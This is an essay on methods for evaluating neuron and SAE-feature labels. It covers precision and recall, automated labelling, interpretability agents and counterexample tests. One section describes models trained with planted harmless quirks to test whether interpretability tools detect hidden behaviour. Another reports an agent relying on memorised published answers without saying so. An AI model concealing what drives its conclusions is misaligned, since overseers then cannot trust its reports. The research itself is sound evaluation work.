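In the follow-up *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve neurons by hand, using what they had learned from the network's weights. These responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the real neurons did. If the explanation had left out something essential about how the network detects curves, the artificial ones would probably have behaved differently. However, a comparison on drawn curves can't rule out that the real neurons have a second function that appears only on other kinds of images.

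### What off-target firings at low activation can mean

In the curve study, the lower part of the range contained labelling errors, near misses and possibly noise. Other studies have found the same mixture, along with cases where the original label was too narrow or wrong.

One of Bricken and colleagues' SAE units responds to Arabic script, which is easy to identify automatically. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the unit fires. That share rises from 25% when the unit is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. Even a token that barely activates the unit is therefore about 190 times as likely to be in Arabic script as a random token, although three quarters of these weakly activating tokens aren't.

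Bricken and colleagues suggest that inconsistent weak firings could occur because an SAE unit points in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose a coffee unit is tilted 20 degrees from the network's coffee direction towards a perpendicular direction for tyres. Coffee at full strength gives an activation of cos 20° = 0.94, and tyres at full strength give sin 20° = 0.34. Even texts entirely about tyres therefore activate the unit only in the lower part of its range. Their second network, which differed from the first only in its random starting point, had a similar Arabic unit that was more specific at activations below 1, which suggests that some of the first unit's weak firings were due to chance in training.

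Apparent noise can also come from the labels. Another of their units responds to DNA sequences, but it often fired weakly on text that an automatic test for long strings of the letters A, T, C and G had rejected. When the researchers checked a random sample of these cases, all but two were DNA sequences that the test had missed, for instance because they contained spaces. Here the unit was more accurate than the labels, as the curve researchers had argued for 3b:379.

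#### Labels that are too narrow

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes an SAE unit from a model that sorts news articles by topic. The unit's strongest activations were on text about nuclear and atomic weapons. At weaker activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, the examples were about troops, attacks, threats and a prime minister's plans, which the paper describes as a broadening towards international conflict. If the unit detects international conflict, nuclear weapons are only its most extreme case, and a label based on the top examples would be much too narrow.

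The second unit's top examples were about the Space Shuttle. At lower activations, it fired on a space probe and a private spaceship, but also on "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. This looks more like a partial response to the word "shuttle" than a response to a broader theme.

Kerrigan and colleagues also count an example about the USS *Enterprise* as unrelated to space, because they take it to be the aircraft carrier. But the excerpt reads "like something from the uss enterprise", which sounds more like the *Star Trek* spaceship, and the next example mentions *Star Trek*. A few words of context are often too little to label a weak firing. When five PhD students tried the researchers' tool, a common request was to see the whole article. The two units are illustrations with six examples per range, so they can't show how often this kind of change occurs.

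In InceptionV1, one neuron in the layer after 3b seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded more weakly to curves at two other angles. Images from the dataset showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so it was a fairly clean detector for tilted circles rather than an impure curve detector. A researcher who dismissed the two weaker responses as noise would have kept the wrong label.

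#### A learned bias in the middle of the range

Examples from the middle of the activation range can also reveal a property that the top examples don't share. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to recognize squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the squares were on the left, the ovals in the middle and the hearts on the right, so position was a useful but unreliable clue to the shape.

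The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, in various positions. Someone looking at them would conclude that the unit responded to shape and size. The researchers then drew six images at random from those scoring around zero. Three weren't squares, and all three were on the left. If position had no influence and a third of such shapes were on the left, all three would be on the left about one time in 27.

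Six images are very few, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had built in the bias themselves. Their experiments with photographs are more convincing. In a set of celebrity portraits, they took images with scores near zero for each hair-colour class, removed those with disputed labels, and sorted the rest into clusters. One cluster contained blonde people with features associated with men, a group that made up 1% of the training data. The researchers increased the number of clusters until a pattern emerged, so their expectations could again have influenced the result.

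They then retrained only the network's last layer on a balanced selection of these images. Accuracy on the group where the network did worst rose from 47.8% to 85.5%. In a second dataset, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, it rose from 68.4% to 87.8%. Average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9% on the portraits and from 98.1% to 97.3% on the birds. The large gains for the worst groups show that the images in the middle contained useful information about the bias.

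O'Mahony and colleagues studied only output units and left the inner layers to future work, so their results don't show that weak firings are equally informative for units inside a network. For an output unit, a score near zero means the network is unsure about the image, so one would expect to find misleading clues there. Weak activation of an SAE unit doesn't have this built-in meaning.

#### Telling the explanations apart

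| Explanation for off-target firings at low activation | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller missed the property | It appears on closer inspection | Ask someone else to relabel a blind mixture of firing and non-firing inputs |
| The label is too narrow | Examples drift gradually to related topics | Write a broader label and test it on new data |
| The unit has a second meaning | Many examples share one unrelated topic | Define that topic separately and compare its frequency with its frequency in the whole dataset |
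| The unit picks up interference or noise | Examples share little or belong to several unrelated topics | Look at the matching unit in a second SAE |

Comparing a neuron with other units is also important. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) divides neurons' activations into ranges and labels each range separately. In some cases, most neurons had almost the same labels, often combinations of colours and backgrounds such as "sky or blue". A researcher studying only one neuron might mistake such a label for a second meaning specific to that neuron.

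### Whether weak firings affect the network

Weak activations that don't fit the label may not matter if they barely affect the network's output. Bricken and colleagues argue that interpreting large activations matters most because they have larger effects. In their single-layer model, a unit's effect on the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. For deeper networks, they have only heuristic arguments. Some common network operations keep only the highest of several values, so a weak activation may have no effect, but in other cases many weak activations may add up.

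*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) defines a direct measure of this. The researcher sets a neuron to zero on each input, records the change in the network's accuracy and prediction error, and calculates what share of the total effect comes from the fraction β of inputs that activate the neuron most. If all inputs matter equally, that share is β. For the invented coffee unit, if effects were proportional to activation, the strongest 5% of firings would account for about 20% of the total effect. Each strong firing would matter much more than a typical weak one, but the other 95% of firings would still produce about 80% of the effect.

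Two experiments suggest that weaker activations matter. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* found that masking lower ranges of activation in an image classifier changed predictions about as much as masking the highest range. These are total effects, so each weak activation could still have less influence if weak activations are more numerous. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that masking only the range associated with a concept disrupted that concept about as much as masking the whole unit, but did less damage to other concepts and to the model's general ability to predict text. The extra damage from masking the whole unit implies that activations outside the range also affect the model. However, the range isn't always the highest one, so the activations outside it aren't always weak.

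The disagreement is clearest over an SAE unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offers several possible explanations for why its units become less specific at lower activations. For example, activation could represent the network's confidence, or a unit could respond weakly to related things, as the bridge unit does to other San Francisco landmarks. The opening post of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, compares the unit's label to calling water "the drowning liquid", objecting that the median text on which the unit fires is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own automated scoring.

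Other landmarks can't fully explain that result. The scoring scale has a separate grade for texts that are only vaguely related, and a text about another landmark in the same city should get at least that grade. The post also criticizes displaying examples in equal-width intervals, because readers can't tell how few firings the upper intervals contain. It suggests printing each interval's share of firings.

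A reply in the same discussion argues that counting every firing equally is also misleading, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. It proposes weighting firings by activation, as the curve researchers did. But it also notes that small activations still matter, and that a unit could combine two features, such as the bridge and positive sentiment. Researchers might understand such a unit when the bridge dominates without knowing what it contributes at lower activations.

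Another suggestion is to ignore all firings below about half the maximum. For the invented coffee unit, this would leave 500 firings, 84% of them about coffee. That may be good enough for finding texts that are clearly about coffee, if the label states the threshold. But it would not fully describe what the unit does, because it would leave out 77% of the coffee firings and 80% of the total activation.

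## Scoring a label by its false alarms and misses

Ignoring the coffee unit's weaker firings removes most of its firings on unrelated tokens, but also discards most of the coffee tokens. We can measure both effects by treating the unit as a coffee detector and counting its false alarms and misses. A false alarm is a firing on a token that isn't about coffee, and a miss is a coffee token on which the unit doesn't fire.

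### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that have the labelled property. Recall is the share of inputs with the property on which the unit fires. If T is the number of correct firings, F the number of false alarms and M the number of misses, then

precision = T / (T + F)

recall = T / (T + M)

F1 = 2T / (2T + F + M).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

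Suppose 4,000 of the million tokens in the dataset are about coffee. The unit's scores then depend heavily on what counts as a firing.

| Lowest activation counted as a firing | Firings | About coffee | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | 10,000 | 1,820 | 18% | 46% | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 2,000 | 1,020 | 51% | 25.5% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 420 | 84% | 10.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 2.5% | 0.05 |

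The unit isn't a good coffee detector at any of these thresholds, but a researcher could make it look like one by reporting only the 84%. Researchers should therefore report both precision and recall, at a threshold chosen in advance.

Looking at the top twenty examples amounts to setting the threshold so high that only twenty tokens pass. Precision is 100% only at that threshold, where recall is 0.5%. Nobody could calculate recall from the examples alone, because the same twenty could come from a dataset with 20 coffee tokens or 400,000.

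Recall is also harder to measure. The unit misses 2,180 coffee tokens among the 990,000 tokens on which it doesn't fire. A random sample of 1,000 of those 990,000 would contain about two coffee tokens, and 11% of such samples would contain none, which would make recall look perfect. A more efficient method is to look for coffee texts without using the unit, for example by having a language model flag candidates for people to check. Searching for the word "coffee" would be easier, but it would leave out texts that mention only a flat white, and so overestimate the recall of a unit that responds mainly to the word.

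### How the test set changes the score

Researchers often test a label on equal numbers of inputs with and without the property. This can raise precision enormously without any change in the unit. If the unit fires on a share r of inputs with the property and a share f of the others, and the property occurs in a share p of the test set, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

The coffee unit has r = 0.455 and f = 8,180/996,000, or about 0.008. In the original dataset, where p is 0.004, precision is 18%. It rises to 86% if a tenth of the test tokens are about coffee, and to 98% if half are. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of test inputs that have the property.

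Accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, can be misleadingly high when the feature is rare. On the original dataset, the coffee unit classifies 99.0% of tokens correctly, but a unit that never fires would get 99.6%.

The choice of texts that don't activate the unit matters just as much. A different unit might fire on all coffee texts and nothing else, but have the vague label "food and drink". A reader who knows only the label gets 50 texts that activate the unit and 50 random texts that don't, and has to say which are which. If 4% of the random texts mention food or drink, the reader will wrongly pick about two of them, so the label scores 98%. The correct label, "coffee", would score 100%, but that difference is too small to detect reliably with only 100 texts.

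If near misses, such as texts about tea, soup and restaurants, replace the random texts, "food and drink" falls to 50%, no better than guessing, while "coffee" still scores 100%. Researchers can find near misses in the dataset or write their own.

### Automated labelling step by step

The language models that now write most labels can also score them. Once the unit's activations have been recorded, a typical pipeline has three steps:

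1. Show a language model some texts on which the unit fires, with the firing tokens marked, and have it write a short label.
2. Give a model only the label and some other texts, and have it predict where the unit fires.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and their scoring method set the pattern for later work. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

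*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares ways of choosing the examples in step 1. Labels written from top examples were concise and fitted those examples well, but often failed to cover the rest of the unit's firings. Labels written from a random sample of firings covered more, but sometimes fitted the top examples less well. Sampling equally from each tenth of the activation distribution could produce labels too broad to be useful. Sampling the whole range may therefore suit checking a label better than writing one.

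The paper also replaces the correlation score with simpler tasks. In "detection", a model reads the label and decides whether a whole text activates the unit. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the unit. A label that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Both tasks include texts that don't activate the unit, so they can reveal both misses and false alarms.

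| Texts used for scoring | What the score can reveal | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | Whether the strongest firings fit the label | Weaker false alarms and all misses |
| Half top examples, half random texts | Also whether the label is so broad that it fits most texts | Weaker false alarms, and labels that are moderately too broad |
| Random texts only | Both kinds of error, in their natural proportions | Almost everything about a rare unit, unless the sample is huge |
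| Firings from every activation level, plus texts without firings | False alarms at each level, and some misses | Near misses, unless researchers include them |

Thorough scoring is expensive. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 on labels for 540 SAE units and $45 on scoring them. This cost helps explain why researchers often score labels on a mix of top examples and random texts, since a few strong firings give a stable score cheaply.

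### How high-scoring labels fared

To find out what a high score guarantees, Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labels. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences, and the researchers measured how often the neuron failed to fire on them. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered it. They removed ambiguous and incorrect cases from the tests.

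The neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases their labels covered (recall), but the labels covered only 50% of the neurons' firings (precision). The paper swaps these two names because it treats the label as predicting the neuron. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with neurons at random, so the labels contained real information. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

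The original score did not predict which labels were better. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, although a weak correlation isn't surprising when all the labels scored between 0.8 and 1.

Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001", and the label is scored on five top examples and five random texts. The top examples all contain "2000", so the label fits them. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. The label will therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

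The 50% precision may understate how well the label fits, because the researchers counted every activation above zero as a firing. The invented coffee unit's precision would also be much lower counting every activation above zero than counting only those above half its maximum. The same objection doesn't apply to the 64% recall, because a higher threshold could only have lowered it.

Some of the labels, such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of all the labels from the 2023 project contained the phrase "related to". Others named a general concept and then a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron responds to periods but ignores question marks, only the second half of that label is right. A researcher who hopes to confirm the label can choose the reading that fits after seeing the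 result.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics by damaging correct labels and checking whether the scores fell. For each neuron, they started with a list of the inputs that had the property best describing it. In one test, they removed a random half of the inputs from the list, as if the label were too narrow. In the other, they added random inputs until the list had doubled in length, as if the label were too broad. The table gives the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. It again uses the definitions of precision and recall given above, which are the reverse of the paper's.

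| Metric | Noticed a label too narrow | Noticed a label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, on random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, on half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Precision can't fall when a label gets broader, because every firing that fitted the old label still fits the new one. This is why top-activating examples can make an overly broad label look correct. If a neuron fires on cats and dogs, its firings fit "animals" as well as "pets". Only recall shows that "animals" is wrong, because the neuron doesn't fire on bears or flamingos.

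The two correlation rows use the same formula and differ only in which inputs they include. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those that represent an image classifier's output classes. They scored every neuron with every candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored 0.88 on random inputs, the best of all the metrics, but 0.66 on half top-activating and half random inputs. F1 scored 0.81, perhaps because it depends on a threshold and no single threshold suits every neuron.

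Most of the failures occurred because the simulated neurons fired rarely. For neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except precision detected a label that was too broad. As firing became rarer, the scores of the failing metrics hardly changed when the researchers doubled the number of inputs the label covered. SAE units fire rarely by design, so the choice of metric matters most for them.

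In practice, a label that is too broad usually extends to related things, such as from coffee to drinks, rather than to random ones. Repeating the test with real broader categories gave essentially the same results. But a metric passes if its score falls even slightly, so passing shows only that it can register an error, not that the drop would be large enough to notice in a small test.

#### Several scores for one label

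A single number can't show whether the label or the unit is at fault. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore score each label in several ways. Apart from one score based on steering the model's output, they are:

- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score is high if they activate the unit more strongly than random texts do.
- Responsiveness: a language model rates natural texts for the labelled concept, and the score is high if texts with the concept activate the unit more strongly than texts without it.
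- Purity: the same rated texts show whether strong activations occur only with the concept.

Purity is an average of precision over all thresholds. Going from the highest threshold to the lowest, it multiplies the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

average precision = Σ (recall now − recall at the previous threshold) × precision now.

With the four thresholds in the coffee table, this comes to 0.025 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.84 + 0.15 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.21. The coffee tokens on which the unit never fires add almost nothing.

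The scores can separate problems that look alike in the top examples. One unit responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Natural texts that activated the unit contained the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity were high. New texts about belts mostly didn't activate it, so clarity was low.

Puri and colleagues then examined published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% that scored best on the older task of predicting activations were only slightly clearer and more responsive than average, and had lower purity. Selecting labels by the older score would therefore have made false alarms more common. This supports Huang and colleagues' finding with a newer model and a different test.

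FADE discards texts that its language model rates as partly expressing the concept. These ratings are unreliable. GPT-4o mini, the usual rater, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on only 44.8% of the texts that GPT-4o had put in this category, compared with 93.4% of those it had rated as lacking the concept. But the discarded texts include many of the near misses that would best show that a label is vague. FADE also deliberately includes many top-activating texts, so its purity scores don't measure what share of a unit's firings in ordinary text fit the label.

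### A current pipeline that still relies on top examples

Researchers still rely on top examples despite these criticisms. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label an SAE unit from its direction in activation space, without being given any texts. Their training data came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of units with automatically written labels.

In a first check by hand of 200 random units from one SAE, the top examples for 155 units had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Only 23 of the other 45 units had an accurate label, or 11.5% of the sample. Someone browsing such a collection for an expected feature will find a label for almost anything, but most of those labels will be wrong or belong to units with no clear pattern.

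The researchers therefore used a language model as a filter. They gave it each label with up to 12 of the unit's top examples and described the token with the highest activation as "the primary evidence". To qualify for training, a label had to match at least 87.5% of the examples in the final round and score at least 4 out of 5 for both consistency and specificity. The researchers told the model to give low scores to vague labels such as "important words".

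This filter probably removes many bad labels, and the researchers found that 50 randomly chosen labels that passed it were generally sound. But it doesn't check weaker firings or texts on which the unit doesn't fire, so the invented coffee unit would pass easily despite its precision of 18%. The filter also has to rate how consistent the examples are while ignoring the label, although the label is in the same prompt. Rating the examples before revealing the label would be a simple improvement.

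The best model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% to 81% of units, depending on the test set. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this measures agreement, not correctness. Their model doesn't see top examples when it labels a unit, but it learned from labels based on them, and the test compares its labels with more labels of that kind.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model that can run experiments on a network and revise its hypotheses between them. It can in principle look for counterexamples, but the rule-discovery studies by Jhaveri and Bertolazzi and their colleagues suggest that models given this freedom often choose tests that fit their current guess.

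In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to study attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In each round, the agent interpreted the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. Requiring several hypotheses is a sensible control because it makes the agent consider alternatives before testing. The agent used an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 experimental calls for each part of the network.

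The researchers compared the agent's conclusions with published explanations for six tasks, using GPT-5 to judge which explanation each conclusion matched. The agent did about as well as a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The agent's extra experiments may have added little, but the comparison did not measure how thoroughly each hypothesis was tested.

The published explanations weren't always right either. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published label.

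A more serious problem was that Claude already knew some of the answers. One task used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". When asked directly, Claude listed the heads that published work had identified for this task and described what they did. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered the published findings. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so reading its reports would not have revealed the problem.

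Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones to try to tell whether Claude was relying on the evidence or on memory. Performance dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the results were scrambled. The drop shows that Claude used the experiments. Its good performance at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because Claude could have recognized the real pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory. Results altered to support a different answer would be a better test, since an agent that relied on memory would still give the published answer.

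The study didn't measure how often the agent sought evidence against its own hypotheses, so it can't show whether agents have the same confirmation bias as people. It does show that an agent can start out expecting an answer that nobody gave it. A fair test would need networks whose explanations have never been published.

### Judges who know the expected answer

Even if the labels are sound, a judge looking for a particular feature may be too willing to see it in them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have harmless quirks and tested whether interpretability methods could reveal them. Some models favoured Italian food, for example, and others mentioned submarines whenever the topic was military.

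For the SAE test, the researchers ran each model on 50 prompts unrelated to its quirk. They took up to 150 units whose activations had risen most compared with the original model, and looked up their Neuronpedia labels. A language model that was given the quirk then classified each label as relevant or not, by majority vote over five attempts. The paper describes this test as unblinded.

In the highest-scoring Italian-food model, 7.0% of the active units had relevant labels. As a control, the researchers also applied each judge to models with the other quirk, where any relevant labels would have to be accidental. From these scores, they estimated a noise floor that only 5% of accidental results should exceed. The floor for Italian food was 7.5%, so the 7.0% was no evidence of the quirk.

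Only one of the twelve models, a submarine model, exceeded its noise floor, scoring 6.2% against a floor of 5.7%. With a 5% error rate, twelve models with no real signal would produce 0.6 such results on average, so this one narrow success is weak evidence of a real signal. The floors are also uncertain, since each is based on only seven control scores.

On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models exceeded their noise floor. The units may contain useful information about the quirk, but a researcher would already have to know the relevant topic to find it this way.

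For two of their other methods, Szablewski and colleagues used a safer design. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk examined the evidence and wrote a hypothesis. A separate judge then compared the hypothesis with the actual quirk. This prevents the expected answer from influencing how the evidence is interpreted, although the judge can still be too generous.

The control with the wrong quirk can also measure a judge's false alarms. In one blinded test, a judge looking for submarines had a noise floor of 6.4% on models that favoured Italian food. Nearly all the accidental matches came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines, which presumably led to descriptions that sounded military. A researcher could run the same check on a judge for coffee labels by giving it labels from units chosen for an unrelated feature, such as court rulings, and counting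 how many it accepts.

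## Building inputs meant to break the label

Precision and recall count only errors on the texts in the dataset, so they will barely reveal that a unit labelled "coffee" actually responds to cafés if the two nearly always appear together. Suppose 99% of the coffee texts in a collection also mention a café. In a random sample of 50 coffee texts, there is a 61% chance that all 50 mention one. A larger sample would include some exceptions, but these tend to be unusual in other ways. If they are mostly customs tariffs and chemistry papers, the unit could fail to activate because the café is missing or because the style is dry.

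Researchers can avoid this by making the inputs themselves. They can try to provoke false alarms by keeping the correlate and removing the property, for example by describing a café where everyone drinks tea. They can also try to provoke misses by keeping the property and removing the correlate, for example by describing someone making coffee in a tent. The drawn arcs in the curve-detector study were inputs of the second kind, because they had no clock face around them.

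A label has to pass both tests, because either one alone can miss a wrong label. A unit that responds to either coffee or cafés will still fire on the tent text, which has coffee but no café, and a unit that responds only to coffee served in cafés will still ignore the tea text, which has a café but no coffee. Writing the texts in pairs that differ by a few words keeps most other things the same. Spelling can be a correlate too, since one reported coffee feature also fires on coffins.

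Existing text can supply some of the near misses. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) uses similarity to find "close negative" sentences. These refute labels more effectively because automatically written labels tend to be too broad. This method works only if the dataset contains such sentences.

### When the correlate is a style of writing

Abstract properties are particularly hard to separate from their correlates because people and models express them in characteristic ways. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) selected SAE units that distinguish good from bad reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. The selected units separated the two classes with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.005 for all units together.

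However, three layout features recovered most of the separation: the length of the text, whether it contained a closed block, and whether it had a boxed answer. The paper concludes that much of the difference between "good" and "bad" reasoning was whether the solution was complete. The useful inputs would be complete solutions with bad reasoning, and good reasoning that breaks off before the answer. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because good solutions usually reach an answer.

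### The search for reasoning units

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used both kinds of input on a large scale. They required a genuine reasoning unit to meet three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it doesn't fire on other text just because the text contains phrases such as "therefore".
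- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

They looked for candidates by comparing passages of reasoning with passages from the Pile. The reasoning came from two datasets, one of difficult maths problems and one of general questions. They took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded each unit's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the units by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of the typical spread:

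d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / s

s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of passages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations for the two kinds of text. For example, a unit that averages 6 on reasoning and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 5 on both, has a d of 0.8.

Ma and colleagues took the 100 units with the highest d as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations covering six models and several layers, including two runs with other ranking methods.

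Even the best candidates were not very specific to reasoning. In the two runs with other ranking methods, a candidate activated more on a passage of reasoning than on a passage of other text only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. The two reasoning datasets also produced different candidates. A general reasoning unit should be in the top 100 for both datasets, but for the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 units were.

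### Inserting a unit's favourite tokens

To test the candidates for spurious correlation, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences that activated each unit most on reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 passages of non-reasoning text and compared the activations with those on unaltered passages. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or replacing random words. They then classified each unit using the method that had the largest effect on it.

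| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Average share of candidates | Range over 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5–0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2–0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's main result, that 45–90% of candidates responded to inserted tokens, combines the first three classes. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the appendix lists two configurations at 43% and two at 95–96%.

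A unit's average needed to rise by a fifth of a standard deviation for it to be labeled "weakly token-driven", so a unit with that label may have responded only slightly. In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, insertion closed 94% of the gap in mean activation between non-reasoning and reasoning text, but only 36% of the gap in the median. A minority of very strong responses therefore accounts for much of the effect.

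Using the best of eight methods produces few false positives from random variation, which isn't the main problem here. With 500 passages in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.06. A unit that insertion doesn't affect would reach 0.2 by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so trying all eight methods would misclassify fewer than 1% of such units.

The larger problem is that the comparison passages had nothing inserted. Any three out-of-place tokens might change a unit's activation, particularly at the start of a passage. In one configuration, the start was the most effective place for about 70% of candidates. Inserting random tokens in the same places would show how much of the effect comes from inserting any tokens at all.

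This test also works only for some labels. Inserting "espresso" into a text about tax law produces a text that mentions coffee, so even a perfect coffee unit would count as token-driven. Inserting three words such as "wait" and "therefore" doesn't turn a text into reasoning, so the test is more informative for a reasoning label.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Up to 20 context-dependent units from each configuration went through a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a unit's top tokens and some passages that strongly activated it, and proposed a pattern the unit might detect. It then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the strongly activating passages, meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

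A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it activated the unit at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini could repeat the process for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then judged whether the unit was a genuine reasoning unit.

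None of the 248 units in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 from the other runs. Some of the evidence is convincing. "Reasoning" is clearly the wrong label for one unit, which fired just as strongly on a text about wiping crumbs off a table as on careful planning, as long as the text began with "First, I need to". The unit did not fire on a paraphrase about adding 7 marbles and 2 marbles that left out that phrase.

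Other counterexamples are weaker. Gemini classified a text as non-reasoning in which someone looks up the recommended pressure to work out whether a car's tyres are properly inflated. That is simple reasoning, and a unit that detects reasoning should probably activate on it. Another paraphrase reduced a passage that plans an answer to a single statement that context helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries. If the paraphrase removed the reasoning, the unit's failure to activate is not evidence against the reasoning label.

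### Could a genuine reasoning unit have passed?

Gemini's task was to propose a "linguistic or structural pattern" for each unit, write texts that would expose it, and decide whether they did. This setup can give the refuter its own confirmation bias toward superficial patterns, because it looks for them, chooses the tests and judges the results.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a good unit responds correctly to 90% of the difficult texts that Gemini writes. Ten rounds give it 50 chances of a false positive and 50 of a false negative. If its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of making at least three errors of a given kind and a 79% chance of making at least three of each, so most good units would fail.

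But the search was usually much shorter. Of the 153 units for which the paper reports the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two. With ten texts of each kind, the same good unit would fail only about 0.5% of the time. Repeated searching alone therefore can't explain most of the failures, although mistakes about which texts contain reasoning still could. The worry is more serious for the three units that used all ten rounds.

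A test that no unit can pass would also produce 0 passes out of 248. The best way to check for this would be to include a positive control, meaning a unit that researchers already know to be sound, but the paper doesn't report one.

Let s be the share of sound units that would pass. With no passes in 248 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the true pass rate is about 1.2%, so at most 1.2%/s of the candidates could be sound. If s is 90%, the limit is 1.3%, which would be strong evidence against the reasoning label. If s is 10%, the limit is 12%. If s is 1%, the limit is above 100%, so the result rules nothing out. These limits treat the units as independent, but units from the same SAE can resemble one another, so the limits may be too low.

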